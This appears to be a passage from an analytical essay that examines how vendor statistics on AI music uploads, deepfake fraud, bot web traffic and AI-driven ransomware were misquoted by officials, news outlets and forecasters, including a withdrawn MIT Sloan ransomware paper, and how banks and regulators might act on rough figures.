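The upload share is the right figure for someone who has to store, screen or label the tracks. Deezer now plans to delete AI tracks that nobody has played for six months, and the size of that job depends on how many are uploaded. For a musician worried about income, AI tracks' share of royalty-earning plays is more useful, and on Deezer it is under 1% even at the lower fraud rate. The share of people with an AI track in their playlists is more relevant to a debate about labels, since labels are useful to anyone who might come across an AI track.

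Using the upload share to estimate how much AI music people hear on Deezer would be off by a factor of at least 17. Graphite's figures show a similar but smaller gap between AI's share of new articles and its share of search results.

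## How officials and forecasters have used the figures

Central banks and governments quote vendor figures too. Michael Barr (2025), in *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*, a speech he gave as a US Federal Reserve governor, reported that deepfake attacks had risen twentyfold in three years. His footnote cites a press release from Signicat, a European company that sells identity checks. FF News' *Fraud Attempts With Deepfakes Have Increased by 2137%* carries the release, which gives the 2,137% rise and then describes a survey of more than 1,200 people at financial and payment firms. The figure came from Signicat's own detection data, though readers could easily think it came from the survey.

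### Barr's twentyfold rise

The release draws on Signicat's 2024 report *The Battle Against AI-driven Identity Fraud*, whose survey closed on 23 April of that year. The three years Barr cited therefore probably ended about a year before he spoke.

The report also gives the growth in two ways that don't agree, and Barr quoted the lower figure. Deepfakes went from 0.1% of fraud attempts to about 6.5%, a 65-fold rise, but the report puts the increase at 2,137%, or about 22-fold. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, since even a starting share of 0.149% would make it a 44-fold rise. If the 2,137% refers to the number of deepfakes instead of their share, the gap is wider, because fraud attempts of all kinds rose 80% over the same period and the number of deepfakes should therefore have risen about 117-fold.

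He left out the report's most alarming figure, that 42.5% of detected fraud attempts use AI. That is the average guess of 1,206 fraud managers, and no more than a third of them had heard of any one AI technique on the survey's list. Biometric Update's *Sophisticated, industrialized fraud demands proactive identity defense* reports that respondents to Signicat's 2025 survey said one in five transactions and new customers were fraudulent. Entrust, which counts fraud attempts instead of asking managers, found a rate of 9.5% in cryptocurrency, the worst-hit industry in its data.

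Barr also told his audience that over 10% of companies had reported deepfake fraud attempts, a figure from a survey by the website business.com. In *Fed Warns* (2025), the OECD's AI incident monitor then classified press coverage of the speech as an "AI Incident", meaning harm had already happened, and cited that figure as its reason. But the figure would include failed attempts, such as a call in which an executive recognized a fake voice and hung up.

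Most of Barr's proposals don't depend on any of these numbers. He wants banks to look harder at who receives large or unusual payments, train their staff and share data on fraud, and he wants heavier penalties for criminals who use AI. In one case from his speech, an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent thieves $25 million after a deepfaked video meeting, and that case alone would justify most of these measures. His advice on identity checks is conditional, since he wants them to evolve "to the extent deepfakes increase".

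Voice analysis differs from the other tools he suggests because its value depends on how common deepfakes are. At Pindrop's 2024 rate of about 15 deepfake frauds per million calls, the accurate detector in the earlier bank example would raise about 67 false alarms for each fraud it caught. At 1,500 per million, it would raise two false alarms for every three frauds it caught. A bank that knows only that deepfakes have increased twentyfold can't tell which rate it faces.

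### Eight million deepfakes and a forecast about bots

When the UK government announced a framework for testing deepfake detectors, it cited a figure of 8 million deepfakes shared in 2025, which began as a projection. It plans to test leading detectors against real threats such as sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation, and then set expectations for industry. The tests would be worth doing even if the true number were 800,000. They could also show how often detectors miss deepfakes, which the 8 million figure doesn't include and which anyone would need to know to correct a count.

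In a later case study, the UK government relies more heavily on the figure, claiming that "this huge rise" has left people unsure which online material is genuine, exposed them to more scams and eroded trust. Those effects depend on how many people saw the deepfakes and believed them, which a count of shared files doesn't measure.

News outlets changed the figure, presenting it as either a maximum or a minimum. TechRepublic's *UK to Unveil 'World-First' Deepfake Detection Plan* reported "up to" eight million deepfake images, while West Midlands News reported "more than" eight million videos, images and audio files. Cyprus Mail's *Britain to work with Microsoft to build deepfake detection system* (2026) kept the word "estimated" but cited "government figures" as the source.

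Bot shares have entered official material through the same OECD monitor. Its entry *Cloudflare CEO Predicts AI Bots Will Surpass Human Web Traffic by 2027* (2026) treats the shift Prince forecast as credible and able to overwhelm web infrastructure, though it carries a disclaimer that the monitor doesn't represent the OECD's official views. Prince had forecast that *bots* would pass humans in web traffic, but the entry changes this to *AI bots*, which averaged only 4.2% of HTML requests on Cloudflare's network in 2025.

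The entry also links the forecast to overload, which the forecast can't measure. Overload depends on the resources needed to serve the requests, and at Wikimedia bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic.

### Which quantity each decision needs

| Decision | Quantity it needs | Does the quantity exist? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How banks verify customers | Attempts per million calls or checks, and losses per successful attack | Partly. Pindrop's data give a rate for 2024, and the FBI counts losses from complaints that mention AI |
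| Whether to require labels on AI content | Share of what people see or hear | For music on Deezer and Apple Music, and roughly for articles in search results. Not for images or video |
| How much server capacity a site needs | Bot requests, weighted by what they cost to serve | Yes, for sites that keep good logs |
| How to filter text for training AI models | AI share of the crawled text, counted by words | Roughly. Pew's 10% counts English-language pages |
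| What standard a deepfake detector must meet | Miss and false positive rates on real material | Not yet. The British framework could supply them |
| How much to refund advertisers | Bot share of the impressions on the bill | Not in public |

The middle column omits the web-wide bot share because no one in the table runs the whole web. A site owner who needs to buy servers can get better data from the site's own logs than from any vendor.

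For the first row, vendors have begun to publish levels as well as growth rates. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *One in every 100 identity check failures involves a deepfake document, image* (2026) has a clear denominator, failed checks. Its figure is far lower than Signicat's one in 15 fraud attempts, but the two aren't directly comparable because failed checks presumably include honest customers with blurred photos. If a bank fails one check in 20, the LexisNexis figure implies a deepfake in every 2,000 checks. If 2% of its checks are fraud attempts, Signicat's figure implies one in every 750. The bank knows its own failure rate, so it can apply the LexisNexis figure to its own checks, which it couldn't do with "up 2,137%".

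### Scoring the forecasts

Prince predicted in March 2026 that bots would pass humans in 2027, according to Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare CEO*. Less than three months later, he announced that they already had. His predicted date was 12 months too late, according to TechRadar's *Cloudflare chief says humans will soon be 'a rounding error'*.

That score is wrong on both of Cloudflare's measures. Bots already made about 57% of HTML requests at the start of 2025, so the event had happened more than a year before he predicted it. Bots made 35.5% of all requests in the third quarter of 2026, up 5.4 points in a year, and at that pace they would reach half in 2029.

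FlowingData's *Bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026) shows how mixing the two measures can produce a false trend. FlowingData compared Prince's announcement with a bot share of 30% nine months earlier and asked whether the share would be 90% next year. The 30% matches bots' share of all requests, which had risen to only about 35% by June.

Prince reasoned that a person might visit five websites for a task while an agent might visit 5,000. If that were typical, agents would generate as much traffic as people once they handled about one task in a thousand. Sandi Besen, a researcher at IBM, estimated that a research agent makes about 20 searches. If an agent made 20 visits for every five by a person, agents would have to handle one task in five to match people's traffic.

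| Forecast | Result so far | Whose data decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prince: bots pass humans in 2027 | Already true for HTML in early 2025, not yet true for all requests | Cloudflare |
| Pindrop: phone fraud rate up 4% in 2024 | Up 26% | Pindrop |
| Pindrop: deepfake fraud up 162% in 2025 | "AI fraud" up 1,210% | Pindrop |
| Juniper, 2019: ad fraud of $100 billion in 2023 | $84 billion | Juniper |
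| Deloitte: fraud losses grow 32% a year to 2027 | $20.9 billion in 2025, against $21.4 billion on that path | FBI |
| Shufti: deepfake identity fraud up 495% in 2026 | Open | Shufti |
| Cloudflare's finance chief: machine traffic 1,000 times human traffic within five years | Open | Probably Cloudflare |

Pindrop's forecasts were much too low, which suggests that vendors don't always exaggerate what is coming. But the second Pindrop row may compare two different things, because the company seems to have widened its definition of AI fraud. Nobody outside Pindrop can tell how much of the forecast error came from additional fraud and how much from relabelling.

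The Cloudflare forecast in the last row comes from Thomas Seifert. Cloudflare's network had about 0.55 bot requests for every human request in the third quarter of 2026, so the ratio would have to grow about 4.5-fold every year for five years to meet the forecast. The ratio grew by 28% in the year to that quarter. Starting from the HTML ratio would lower the required growth only to about 3.7-fold a year. Agents could speed up growth a great deal, but it would have to be far faster than the recent trend for the forecast to come true.

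### When a vendor is the judge

Deloitte's is the only forecast in the table that an outside body's data will confirm or refute. Europol worded the 90% forecast too loosely for any data to test it. Shufti based its forecast on fraud attempts it had tracked itself, Security Management reported. If Shufti changes its detector or gains a large new client before the forecast comes due, its figures could change without any change in fraud.

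Forecasting questions are often resolved using a vendor's figure because it is public and updated regularly. The outcome then depends on the vendor's definitions, including any it adopts after the question is written. Suppose someone had asked on 1 May 2026 whether the bot share on Cloudflare Radar's "Bot vs. Human" chart would pass 50% before the end of 2027. That share rose from about 32% in April to about 57% in June, mostly because Cloudflare added a content filter to the chart in between. A forecaster who had studied web traffic carefully and answered "no" would have been wrong within weeks.

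The choice of vendor matters just as much. In January 2026 bots made 49% of requests on Fastly's network and 29.6% on Cloudflare's. A forecasting question on whether bots would pass 50% that year would have had nearly even odds if it used Fastly's figures and low odds if it used Cloudflare's.

A better forecasting question would specify the type of request, use a quarterly average and include a rule for what happens if the vendor changes its detector. It could also require figures from two networks to agree. The result still wouldn't measure the whole web, but forecasters would know what they were predicting.

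### The withdrawn ransomware paper

In each of the cases above, a detector had at least examined something. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from MIT Sloan's cybersecurity group and the security firm Safe Security, reported that 80.83% of ransomware attacks used AI. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) The paper based that figure on a list of criminal groups.

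Siegel and colleagues sorted 2,811 recorded attacks by the group responsible. They labelled eight groups as AI users and counted all 2,272 attacks by those groups as AI-driven, whether or not each attack used AI. The evidence for each label is a single footnote. The title of the source for Akira, which had 314 attacks, describes the group as "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025, but the attacks in the count are from 2024.

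The denominator is also much narrower than the paper suggests. A later table lists attacks by ten selected groups, and its 2024 column adds up to exactly 2,811. So the 80.83% is the share of those attacks that came from eight of the groups, all but Play and Medusa. The table's heading also calls all ten groups "AI associated", which would make the share 100%.

The same table allows the calculation for 2023:

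| | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks by the ten groups | 2,751 | 2,811 |
| Attacks by the eight groups labelled as AI users | 2,262 | 2,272 |
| Share labelled as AI-driven | 82.2% | 80.8% |

By the paper's method, AI's share of ransomware fell slightly. I doubt that it did, because the method would give a group's attacks the same label before and after the group started using AI.

The claim became stronger as it was repeated. One passage of the paper attributes the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", while the executive summary describes them as driven by AI. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

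The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He tracks many of the groups and said it wasn't true that they used AI. He also noted that the paper discusses Emotet, malware he said had been gone for years. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes his argument that firms that respond to attacks see hackers getting in the usual ways, such as through stolen passwords and unpatched devices. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* points to a possible conflict of interest, because two MIT professors sit on the board of Safe Security, which funded the collaboration.

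MIT Sloan took the paper down, promised an update and gave its blog post about the study a more neutral title. Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it" and that companies can prepare now. This position is reasonable, but it implies that no measure existed, even though the paper had promised "hard data".

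In this case the number mattered to the advice. Siegel and colleagues urged executives to adopt AI-driven defenses, but if most attackers get in with stolen passwords and through unpatched devices, a company with a limited budget should probably fix those first.

### Acting on rough figures

Good data on a new kind of fraud arrive late. In the report behind Barr's figure, the consultants David Birch and Steve Pannifer explain that some victims never report fraud and that official figures usually come out once a year. If a type of fraud doubles every six months, a year-old figure is only a quarter of the current one. A regulator who waits for solid statistics may be writing rules for a problem that has since changed.

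Many decisions would also be the same across a wide range of estimates. Suppose a bank is considering requiring staff to call customers back before large transfers. The rule costs $100,000 a year and would stop half of the deepfake frauds that now succeed, which cost $20,000 each on average. It pays for itself if there are at least ten such frauds a year. If the available estimates run from 40 to 400, the bank should adopt the rule without paying for a better estimate. If they run from 2 to 40, it needs a better estimate before deciding.

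Some measures barely need an estimate of the threat. In his speech, Barr described a manager at Ferrari who exposed a cloned voice of the chief executive by asking a personal question that only he could answer. The question cost nothing and would have caught a human impersonator too. For a company that could lose $25 million, as Arup did, a check that costs $500,000 a year pays for itself if it prevents one such loss every 50 years.

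This is a good defense of most of what Barr and the British government proposed, but a much weaker one of the ransomware paper, because the growth of a threat doesn't show whether it deserves money that would otherwise go to a larger one. On the phone lines of Pindrop's clients in 2024, deepfake fraud grew far faster than phone fraud in general but added far fewer calls, so a bank that budgeted by growth rate would have spent its money on the smaller problem.

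The figures can also be wrong about the direction of a trend. Vendors widen their detection, win new clients and change definitions, and any of these changes can make a flat trend look like a rise. A cautious official could still act on a rise that two unrelated vendors report, or choose measures that are easy to reverse.

Regulators can act early and still measure the problem. Barr asked banks to report cyber incidents on time and to share data on fraud. If regulators also asked each bank how many deepfake attempts it caught per million checks and how much money it lost to those it missed, they could fill in the first row of the table without relying on a vendor's press release.
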